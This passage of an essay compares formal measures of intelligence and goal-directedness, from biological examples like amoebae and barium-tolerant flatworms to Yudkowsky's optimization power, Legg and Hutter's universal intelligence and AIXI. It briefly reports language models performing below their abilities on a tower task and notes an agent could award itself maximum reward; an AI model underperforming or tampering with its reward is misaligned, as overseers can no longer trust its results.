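The formula for the random walk is also a problem, because it estimates how long a cell takes to wander 100 µm from its starting point in any direction. Finding one particular patch 100 µm away takes much longer, because the cell usually misses it and wanders off. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that textbooks sometimes divide L² by 2D or 4D instead of D, and they point out that halving the time lowers K by only 0.3, but these versions all estimate the same thing. If the patch is 20 µm wide and at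 the centre of a dish 2 mm across, the standard theory of diffusion gives an average of about 23 days for a cell with D = 35 to find it. At the corrected crawling speed, K would then be 3.6. It would be higher in a larger dish, so the amoeba has no definite K until someone specifies the dish.

K also depends on the distance to the goal. If the cell crawls at speed v, it takes time L/v to get there, and the ratio of L²/D to L/v is Lv/D. K is therefore one unit higher for the same amoeba when its goal is ten times as far away.

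Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the amoeba's problem space. Its states are about 500 patches of cell membrane, its moves are the pushes of the foot, and one constraint is the tension at which the cell's outer layer stops a push. The horizon is about one step, because cyclic AMP takes a third of a second to diffuse across the cell. The calculation needs none of this, only a distance, a motility coefficient and a travel time. A better estimate would take both parts of the ratio from the same cells under the same conditions. *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis* has suitable recordings of starved cells, both in steady gradients of cyclic AMP and with no gradient.

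### A flatworm that regrows its head in barium

The second example starts from an experiment in Levin's laboratory. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues kept the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water, worms no longer tolerated barium and lost their heads within a day of returning to it.

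In the tolerant heads, about 2,700 genes were more active or less active than usual. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the worm's recovery as a search for the right genes to change, and they suppose that tolerance takes a joint change in ten of the 2,700. The number of ways to choose ten is

2700!/(10! × 2690!) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁷.

The estimate assumes that each of the worm's roughly 10⁵ stem cells tries one random combination in every 30-hour division cycle. Working through that many combinations would take 5.6 × 10²² cycles, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, more than ten billion times the age of the universe. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio of the two times is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21, or 70 bits.

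Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum. Some of their choices do favour the random search, such as giving it the list of 2,700 genes in advance and letting a success in any one cell count for the whole worm. But they also assume, without arguing for it, that only one of the 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations works. If others also work, a random search finds one sooner.

With 10⁵ cells and a 30-hour cycle, the worm's cells together test one combination every 1.08 seconds on average. If a fraction f of the combinations works, the random search takes about 1.08/f seconds to find one.

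| Share of combinations that work | Average time for random search | K |
|---|---|---|
| Only one in the whole space | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |
| One in 10²⁰ | 3.4 trillion years | 13.5 |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 34 million years | 8.5 |
| One in 10¹⁰ | 340 years | 3.5 |
| One in 3 million | 37 days | 0 |
| One in a million | 12.5 days | −0.5 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Even if only one combination in 10¹⁰ worked, there would be more than 10¹⁷ working combinations. If more than one in 3 million worked, the worm would be slower than chance.

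The choice of ten genes has just as large an effect. K would be about 0.1 if tolerance needed only two particular genes out of the 2,700, and about 44 if it needed twenty. But the only quantity the experimenters timed, the 37 days, hardly affects the result, since halving it would raise K by 0.3.

Levin's laboratory has since repeated the experiment with individual worms. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six undisturbed worms and found only 132 genes that differed in activity. Choosing ten genes from 132 instead of 2,700 would lower K to about 8. The earlier list could still be right, because the new study used whole worms, in which changes confined to the head are harder to detect. Kapsetaki and colleagues also point out that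 the 2019 study did not separate the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head. They controlled for this with six worms that had regrown from tail pieces in clean water, and 42 of the 132 genes had changed in those worms too. Choosing ten genes from the remaining 90 would lower K to about 6.

The 12 worms also had similar solutions. Ten formed one group by gene activity, and the other two may have formed a second, although two worms are too few to be sure. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the worms do not each find a different solution from a large number of possibilities. This could mean that few combinations work, which would support a high K. It could also mean that these worms, which were clones, share an inherited response to disturbed ion levels and search very little. In that case, using the formula would mean attributing to the worm a search that its ancestors made over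 millions of years. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because measuring a worm's gene activity destroys the worm, so nobody has yet followed one worm's path to a solution.

Some of the worms in barium died, and the experimenters analysed only those that had fully regrown. K has no term for such deaths. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a measure for organisms that would handle them better. It builds on Chollet's idea of how efficiently a system gains skill, but counts energy, time and bodily development as resources alongside experience, and counts an improvement only while the organism meets a stated standard of viability. It also asks researchers to report each resource separately, so that readers can see whether a result depends on the weighting. The proposal draws on *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026), which looks to living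 things for a wider range of goal-directed strategies than artificial intelligence has used so far.

### The dispute over cognition without neurons

Chis-Ciure and Levin offer K as a way out of what the philosopher Fred Adams named the "cognition wars". Adams argued in 2018 that people who attribute learning or memory to cells and plants use those words too loosely. In his view, cognition requires representations, which are inner states that are about something, can be false, and present a thing under one aspect rather than another. For example, somebody can believe that the morning star is bright and doubt that the evening star is, although both are Venus.

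Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms have such states in a basic form. A pattern of voltages across the worm's tissues normally corresponds to one head. Experimenters can alter this pattern with a drug that lets ions through cell membranes. The treated worm still looks normal, with one head, but if they cut off both its ends, the middle piece grows a head at each end, and does so again after later cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the pattern represents the body the worm will build if injured, rather than its current body. They add that errors in reading the pattern can also make regeneration go wrong.

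The experiment is good evidence that the tissue stores a target that differs from its present state. But a thermostat set to 25 degrees in a cold room also stores such a target, and Adams requires more than that for cognition. K does not help to answer him, because it has the same value whether or not the solver represents anything. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that K is not automatically cognition in Adams's sense. They end by asking what cognition is if not the thing they have measured, but a critic who already has a definition can answer with it.

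The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects on evolutionary grounds. Biologists identify a trait partly by its ancestry and the body parts that produce it, and she thinks they should treat cognitive abilities the same way. Ascribing memory to anything that does a similar job, on her view, ignores both ancestry and body parts. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that calling a tissue intelligent is a claim about which tools work on it, and that the test of such a claim is whether it leads to new discoveries. They also argue that their problem space takes account of an organism's history, because the constraints and costs in it come from measurements of that particular organism. This second reply is weak so far, since neither value of K is calculated from the detailed measurements of membranes and tissues.

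In 2021, Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on associative learning, the kind that Pavlov demonstrated in dogs, and found that the results for single-celled organisms were limited and that some did not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that these experiments are difficult, and they quote the bee researcher Lars Chittka, who sees no clear line between simple conditioning and cognition because the same neural circuits can support both. His argument is little help with an amoeba, which has no neural circuits. A better reply to Loy and colleagues is that an amoeba can have a K above zero without having learned anything.

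## Measuring how improbable a result would be by luck

To calculate K, an observer has to know which moves an agent could make and what resources each one would use. An older measure needs only the possible results and a ranking of them. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how often a result picked at random would be at least as good as the one an agent achieved. The rarer such results are, the more optimization power the agent has shown.

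Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a measure of intelligence that did not start from human beings. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he dismissed the definitions that Legg had collected from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts".

The observer ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them and counts those that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. If there are N possible outcomes and m of them are at least as good, then

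optimization power = log₂(N/m) bits.

Achieving the second best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

A Rubik's Cube has one solved position among 4.3 × 10¹⁹, so the improbability of solving it by luck is about 65 bits. The figure is the same whether someone solves it in 20 turns, solves it in 40, or turns the faces at random for a trillion years and stops when the cube happens to be solved.

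### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power. The day after publishing the formula, he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" rules out programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

The definition includes the word "efficient" because of natural selection. A random arrangement of matter would practically never be a bee or a beaver, so natural selection has enormous optimization power. But it produced them through millions of generations of trial and error, and Yudkowsky calls it unbelievably stupid by human standards. He suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used.

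Dividing the bits by the number of turns gives a 20-turn solution of the cube a score of 3.3 bits per turn, a 40-turn solution 1.6, and random turning about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. This ranks the three correctly, but it gives strange results when comparing different problems. Flicking a switch to the better of its two positions scores one bit for one action, so it would count as more intelligent than solving the cube in 80 turns, which scores only 0.8 bits per turn.

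K avoids this by counting the resources used inside the logarithm. If a random draw succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p draws on average to succeed, so optimization power is the logarithm of that average. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of turns used gives 65.2 − 5.3 = 59.9 bits for a 40-turn solution, which is the same as a K of 18. The two measures agree here because a random walk on the cube takes about as many turns as there are positions. They differ on the ring road with 20 junctions because a random walk keeps revisiting junctions near its start. Picking one junction in 20 gives 4.3 bits, but a random walk to the far side takes 100 moves on average, which gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

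The economist Robin Hanson objected that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense when a result depends on many different inputs. He recommended a production function, which economists use to relate output to each input separately. Yudkowsky answered that a creative mind often finds a route to its goal that bypasses the existing inputs and outputs. That is true, but it doesn't explain how to combine resources measured in different units, such as seconds and joules, into one total.

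A participant in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* argued that there is no need to divide optimization power by the resources used, because it already reflects resources such as computing time and memory: an AI that wastes time on calculation will achieve less. This works if there is a deadline, but without one the random cube-turner still gets all 65 bits.

### Whose preferences set the ranking

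Suppose a beginner completes the white layer of the cube and then gives up. If only a solved cube counts, all other positions tie for last place and the beginner gets 0 bits. If a completed white layer counts as second best, the beginner gets almost 35 bits, because only about 1.7 billion positions have that layer in place. The observer therefore needs to know what the beginner was trying to do.

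Yudkowsky proposes that an observer should assume a goal only if this shortens the description of what happens. Without this rule, an observer could find optimization anywhere. If 30 coin tosses gave a patternless sequence, the observer could claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence and achieved 30 bits of optimization. But stating the sequence as a goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so it saves nothing. Assuming a goal also saves nothing if every toss lands heads, because "the coin always lands heads" is about as short as "the coin wants to land heads". Goals become useful when an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps. For example, someone watching an expert solve a Rubik's Cube can't guess the next turn but can be confident that the cube will end up solved.

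Yudkowsky also claimed that a highly optimized result is strong evidence that something optimized it. A commenter found an exception. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that there was no optimizer, even though luck does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The number of bits measures only how improbable the result would be by luck, so an observer also has to consider how probable it would be with an optimizer.

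A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes earns log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Oldenziel tried to correct this in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) by using utilities, numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. Like a temperature scale, utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, so multiplying them all by ten or adding 100 to each should not change the score.

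In one attempt, they measured every utility from the worst outcome. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 4 and 8, the best one accounts for 8/12 of the total and scores log₂(12/8), or 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe with no chance of happening raises this score. With an impossible outcome of −1,000 on the list, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, almost exactly what Yudkowsky's formula gives. MacDermott and Oldenziel rejected their formula because they thought such an addition could make the score as low as one liked. They were still right to reject it, since an impossible event should not affect the score at all.

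In a sequel, they gave a case in which the worse choice scores more bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives either 0 or 4 with equal probability has an average utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. They also proved that the only measure meeting six plausible requirements for a better one is expected utility on a different scale.

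### What would have happened anyway

Yudkowsky's simplest formula counts every possible outcome equally, so somebody who is given a solved cube and puts it on a shelf gets 65 bits. To prevent this, MacDermott and Oldenziel use a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimization power becomes

−log₂ P(an outcome at least this good by default).

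If doing nothing is the default, a solved cube stays solved, so the person with the shelf now gets 0 bits. But a scrambled cube has zero probability of ending up solved, so anyone who solves it gets infinitely many bits.

The same difficulty arises for the driver who reaches the opposite side of the ring road in 10 moves. If every junction is equally likely by default, arriving is worth 4.3 bits. If the default is a random walk of 10 moves, the driver arrives only if every move goes in the same direction. That has a probability of 2/2¹⁰, so arriving is worth 9 bits. If the default is a parked car, arriving has a probability of zero and is worth infinitely many bits. One commenter on the essay called finding the default distribution "the entire problem, basically".

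The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort and skill, but the first counts for vastly more bits. A reader had made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2008 about wealth, which also lets people achieve things that are unlikely by default. Optimization power therefore reflects an agent's circumstances as well as its abilities, unless the default distribution already includes the buttons and the money.

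People judge machines against what takes a human some effort, rather than against chance. A solution that is obvious to a person seems likely from the start, so the person gives no credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would never have found it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason why people in 2008 said that artificial intelligence had made no progress. A program can perform far above chance and still be far below the level that takes a human some effort.

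*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) looks at robustness instead of improbability. It defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong one.

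This separates a cube expert from someone who has memorised 20 turns for one scramble. Both get 65 bits, but only the expert will recover if a bystander twists a face halfway through.

Flint also uses his definition to answer two puzzles posed by the researcher Daniel Filan. The first is about a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. If each molecule would otherwise be as likely to be outside as inside, the cap scores one bit per molecule on Yudkowsky's measure, or about 10²⁵ bits for half a litre. Flint replies that the bottle is not an optimizing system, because water that gets out does not go back in. The second puzzle is about the liver. Nobody can earn money without one, so Yudkowsky's measure might count its owner's income as the liver's achievement. Flint replies that an optimizing system need not have a part that does the optimizing, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the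 planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

This answer makes his idea hard to use as a measure of intelligence, because a score has to be assigned to an agent. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimizing system by Flint's definition, though a weak one. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. Flint suggests asking how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, but he doesn't propose a unit of measurement.

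### Comparing actions with a random policy

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an agent's actions rather than its results. They ask how much better an observer can predict the actions by assuming that the agent has a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For each level of success, they construct the policy that achieves this level on average and is otherwise as random as possible. They then take whichever of these policies, π_goal, best predicts the agent. With n options at each decision, the agent's goal-directedness is the average of

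log₂ π_goal(action) − log₂(1/n),

added up over all its decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero.

In one example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and runs towards it with probability 0.8. The best model of the mouse gives running towards the cheese the same probability, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 1 bit. With two options, the formula is the same as for the information in true-or-false answers, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, which would put this last mouse below zero, as Krakauer's definition does.

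If the driver on the ring road has exactly 10 moves, reaching the far side scores 9 bits. The first move adds nothing, because both directions are equally good, and each of the other nine adds one bit. This score equals the driver's optimization power when the default is a random walk of 10 moves.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. The more often they replaced the agent's best moves with random ones, the closer its score got to zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

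The score depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the observer takes its goal to be doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but hard with a wild animal.

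An agent may score low because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(R − R₀)/(R_c − R₀),

where R is the agent's average reward, R₀ is the reward of a uniformly random policy, and R_c is the reward the agent could get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance, 1 means full use, and a negative score means worse than random. In the Two Coins Game, a player who could work out the best guess but always says two heads scores (25 − 33⅓)/(50 − 33⅓), or −0.5.

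Everitt and colleagues estimated R_c by testing language models on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. They first recorded how accurately the model could measure a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy and compared them with its actual towers. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, performed below their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

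Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a lack of willingness, but a model might also do worse on the whole task than on the parts because it lacks the ability to combine several steps. Either way, the score does not measure intelligence, because a very weak agent that does its best gets a 1.

Some recent work does not set the zero of its scale at chance performance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores agents by how often they reach the goal and by the share of their actions that an optimal policy could have chosen. On the ring road, a driver who tossed a coin at every junction would get more than 50% on the second score.

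## Average performance over all computable environments

Yudkowsky wanted intelligence to work across domains, but optimization power, like K, scores an agent on one problem at a time. Legg and Hutter built the variety of problems into the formula. To make the "wide range of environments" in their informal definition exact, Legg and Hutter add up the rewards that an agent would earn in every environment a computer could simulate. The total is the agent's universal intelligence:

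Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−Kol(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The factor 2^(−Kol(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The formula does not compare the agent's performance with chance.

### The formula term by term

V(π, μ) reduces a history of rewards to one number, so the weight given to later rewards matters. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, gave the example of an environment that gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. One agent always acts at random. The other takes the unrewarded action for 100 rounds, then the rewarded one until round 5,000, and acts at random from then on. After 100 rounds, the random agent leads by about 50 to 0. The second agent catches up at about round 200 and leads by 4,900 to about 2,500 at round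 5,000. In the long run, their average rewards per round are the same.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, which multiplies a reward i rounds away by γ^i, where γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any such limit because some task will always need a longer horizon. They also want one definition of intelligence rather than a different one for each γ. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The environment then determines how much early and late rewards matter, and V(π, μ) lies between 0 and 1.

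One objection is that the universe has no such limit on reward. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe has no rewards, and that reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain of touching something hot. Strictly, it should come from a separate goal system. They make this system part of the environment for simplicity. They don't make it part of the agent, because an agent in control of its own rewards could award itself the maximum.

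The sum covers all computable environments because Legg and Hutter wanted the range to be as wide as possible. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each next observation and reward from the history so far. The outcomes can still be random. For example, a very short program can assign a probability of one half to a fair coin landing heads. Without this restriction there would be uncountably many environments, and most would have no finite description and little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction excludes no known law of physics. Critics dispute whether a measure of intelligence should range so widely.

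Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because even a tiny weight would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. People score better on IQ tests by using it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the k-th number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same problem, because many possible environments fit what it has seen so far. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average.

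An intelligent agent won't do well every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He hands over the note if the player answers yes and keeps it otherwise. An intelligent player soon answers yes every time, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

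Kolmogorov complexity, Kol(μ), measures how simple an environment μ is. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. No program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to less than 1, and Υ therefore lies between 0 and 1.

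A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, since it could have intricate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because the agent applies Occam's razor to explanations of its environment, not to strategies for getting reward.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The razor is indeed open to question here, because the formula gives higher scores to agents that expect simplicity without showing that expecting it is intelligent. A weaker argument doesn't need the razor. If the weights have a finite sum, only finitely many environments can have weights above any given positive amount, so all sufficiently complex environments must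 have tiny weights. But this is true of countless other weightings, so it gives no reason to halve the weight for each additional bit of complexity.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out another assumption, that performance in different environments can be compared and combined into one number. Using any single score for general intelligence, including IQ, requires a similar assumption.

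### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test the formula on a series of imaginary agents, including one that acts uniformly at random. A few environments give this agent high rewards whatever it does, but its Υ is low because it exploits no regularity, however simple. Deep Blue also has a very low Υ. It gets high rewards in chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter do not rank Deep Blue against the random agent.

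They rank a very basic learner above both. This agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

The basic learner fails when the reward depends on its own past actions. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment gives a reward only when the agent does something different from what it did last time. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can discover this, so it has a higher Υ. A learner that also plans two rounds ahead does better still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward. Climbing gives none, so an agent that considers only the next reward will climb only by accident, even though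 sliding down in the next round gives more than five times the reward of two rounds of rest.

Legg and Hutter argue for this order without calculating any scores, and they admit that more complex agents are usually hard to compare. They do not know where people would rank, and they suggest that some learning programs might have a higher Υ than a person because the human brain is specialised for human senses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) mentions an experiment with simplified environments in which people did no better than a simple learning program.

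AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier, has the highest score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each the weight 2^(−Kol(μ)). After every round, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted what it saw. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can have a higher Υ, because AIXI starts with the same weights as the formula for Υ. This is unsurprising, since Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, because it would need to know the Kolmogorov complexity of infinitely many environments.

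An agent can have the highest average performance and still do badly in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system would do better because it starts with a lot of knowledge about roads, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats general AI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum of Υ, with AIXI at the far end. It can therefore describe the two regions without setting exact thresholds or measuring Υ.

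Υ is also far from Krakauer's idea of efficiency, because AIXI's unlimited computation does not lower its score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) groups Legg and Hutter's definition with that of the researcher Pei Wang, who requires an intelligent system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter object to including resources, arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They would even accept a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent, provided it worked in enough environments. Υ does reward an agent for learning from few observations, because rounds spent learning often bring no reward.

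### A toy case with four environments

A calculation with only four environments shows how the formula treats chance. Each environment lasts 100 rounds, and the agent chooses left or right in every round. Environment A gives a reward of 0.005 per round for either choice. B gives 0.01 for each left, and its mirror gives 0.01 for each right. C gives 0.01 whenever the choice matches a fixed schedule that alternates left and right, starting with left. The shortest programs for A, B, B's mirror and C are 2, 3, 3 and 4 bits long. Of the three agents, one chooses at random, one always chooses left, and one learns from its rewards.

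| Environment | Weight | Random agent | Always left | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pays for anything) | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (pays for left) | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mirror of B (pays for right) | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C (pays for alternating) | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.400 |

The random agent's score is 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.5/8 + 0.5/16 = 0.281. Almost half of this comes from A, which gives every agent the same reward. The agent that always goes left has the same score, because its gain in B is cancelled by an equal loss in the mirror.

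The counterpart of AIXI in this small world would go left first, because left gives a reward in both B and C. It would identify the environment within two rounds and score 0.436. An equally clever agent that tried to get as little reward as possible would score 0.127. Chance lies exactly halfway between these scores, at about 0.28. A score of 0.3 would therefore be slightly better than chance, but the score alone wouldn't show this.

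If C instead rewarded choosing differently from the last round, as in Legg and Hutter's example, the agent that always goes left would get no reward there. Its score would drop to 0.25, below the random agent's, which would stay at about 0.28. So an agent can do worse than chance just by being rigid, although Legg and Hutter describe random action as the least intelligent policy among agents that are not trying to do badly.

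The toy case can also be played as a single game in which a hidden draw before the first round selects A, B, the mirror or C, with probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The random agent's expected reward is then 0.5 and the learner's is 0.71, which are their earlier scores divided by 9/16, the sum of the weights. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under weak technical conditions, any weighted sum of this kind equals performance in some single environment, up to a constant factor. A single environment can therefore test an agent on as broad a range of problems as all the others together, if the agent doesn't know at the start which kind it will face.

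### Two ways to make chance score zero

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a universal test for machines and living things, including any from other planets. They suggested zero as the natural score for a random agent. To achieve this, they used "balanced" environments, where rewards can be negative and a random agent's expected total reward is zero.

One could balance B in the toy case by deducting 0.01 for every right as well as awarding 0.01 for every left. The mirror and C would change in the same way. A gives every agent the same reward, so it would have to be removed or give no reward. The random agent then scores 0. The learner makes the better choice in 90% of rounds in B and the mirror, scoring 0.8 in each, and in 80% of rounds in C, scoring 0.6. Its weighted score is 0.24. The agent that always goes left also scores 0, but only because B and its mirror have equal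 weights. If B were simpler than its mirror, this agent would score above zero without having learned anything.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, add environments instead of removing them. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and pair every environment with a twin in which each reward has the opposite sign. In B's twin, going left gives a reward of −0.01 a round, and going right gives 0. They require a reference machine on which twins are equally complex, so that both have the same weight. To build one, they take any reference machine and start each program with an extra bit that determines whether the rewards are reversed.

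An agent can have a twin too. It acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Alexander and Hutter prove that on a symmetric machine

Υ(twin of π) = −Υ(π).

An agent that ignores rewards is its own twin, so its score equals its own negative and must be zero. This holds for the random agent and for the agent that always goes left, whatever the weights of B and its mirror.

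In the toy case, the extra bit halves all the weights. Suppose the learner still makes the worse choice in 10% of rounds in the twins of B and the mirror, and in 20% of rounds in the twin of C. It earns 0.9 in B and loses 0.1 in B's twin, for a net 0.8. Its total is 0.8/16 + 0.8/16 + 0.6/32 = 0.119, and the learner's twin scores −0.119.

Many agents that do not act at random also score zero. On the ring road, a driver with a map who always heads for the same address, regardless of reward, has a K of 1. But the driver would go there just as directly if arriving brought a punishment, so the two results cancel and the driver scores zero. A chess program that played to win whatever its rewards were would also score zero. Only behaviour that responds to reward can count as intelligent in this version of Υ, a condition that Krakauer's definition does not have.

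Alexander and Hutter also ask whether a strongly negative score should count as intelligence, as with a person who answers every true-or-false question wrongly. They accept both Υ, as a measure of performance, and its absolute value, as a measure of how consistently an agent pushes its rewards to either extreme. Krakauer's speed test corresponds to the signed Υ. Anyone who knew that an agent's score was negative could benefit from the agent by reversing its rewards. But Alexander and Hutter show that, on some symmetric machines, no program can work out the sign for every agent.

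### Estimating Υ with random programs

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. They compare Υ with the mathematical definition of randomness, which says that a random sequence has no significant regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but defining randomness by a fixed list of checks would be worse, because somebody could then construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of Υ as a definition, but researchers still need numbers to compare real agents.

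One remedy is to replace Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed, with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-test uses such a measure to grade letter sequences by complexity. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that the person or program taking it only predicts and never acts. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test referenced to large language models.

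*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. Researchers can calculate the result, but they first have to choose the tasks and weights, a choice Legg and Hutter had meant their formula to make unnecessary.

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original. They generated programs at random, symbol by symbol, ran each one as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards. The average needs no separate weights, because a random process produces any particular long program less often than a short one. This method also avoids searching for the shortest program. They note that the C-test's designers had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a program 15 symbols long.

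Legg and Veness's reference machine used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction for producing random values. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them, so they discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% stayed within the limit. To give chance performance a score of zero, they began each program with a bit that determined whether its rewards were reversed, and ran every program both ways. Alexander and Hutter later used the same technique in their proof.

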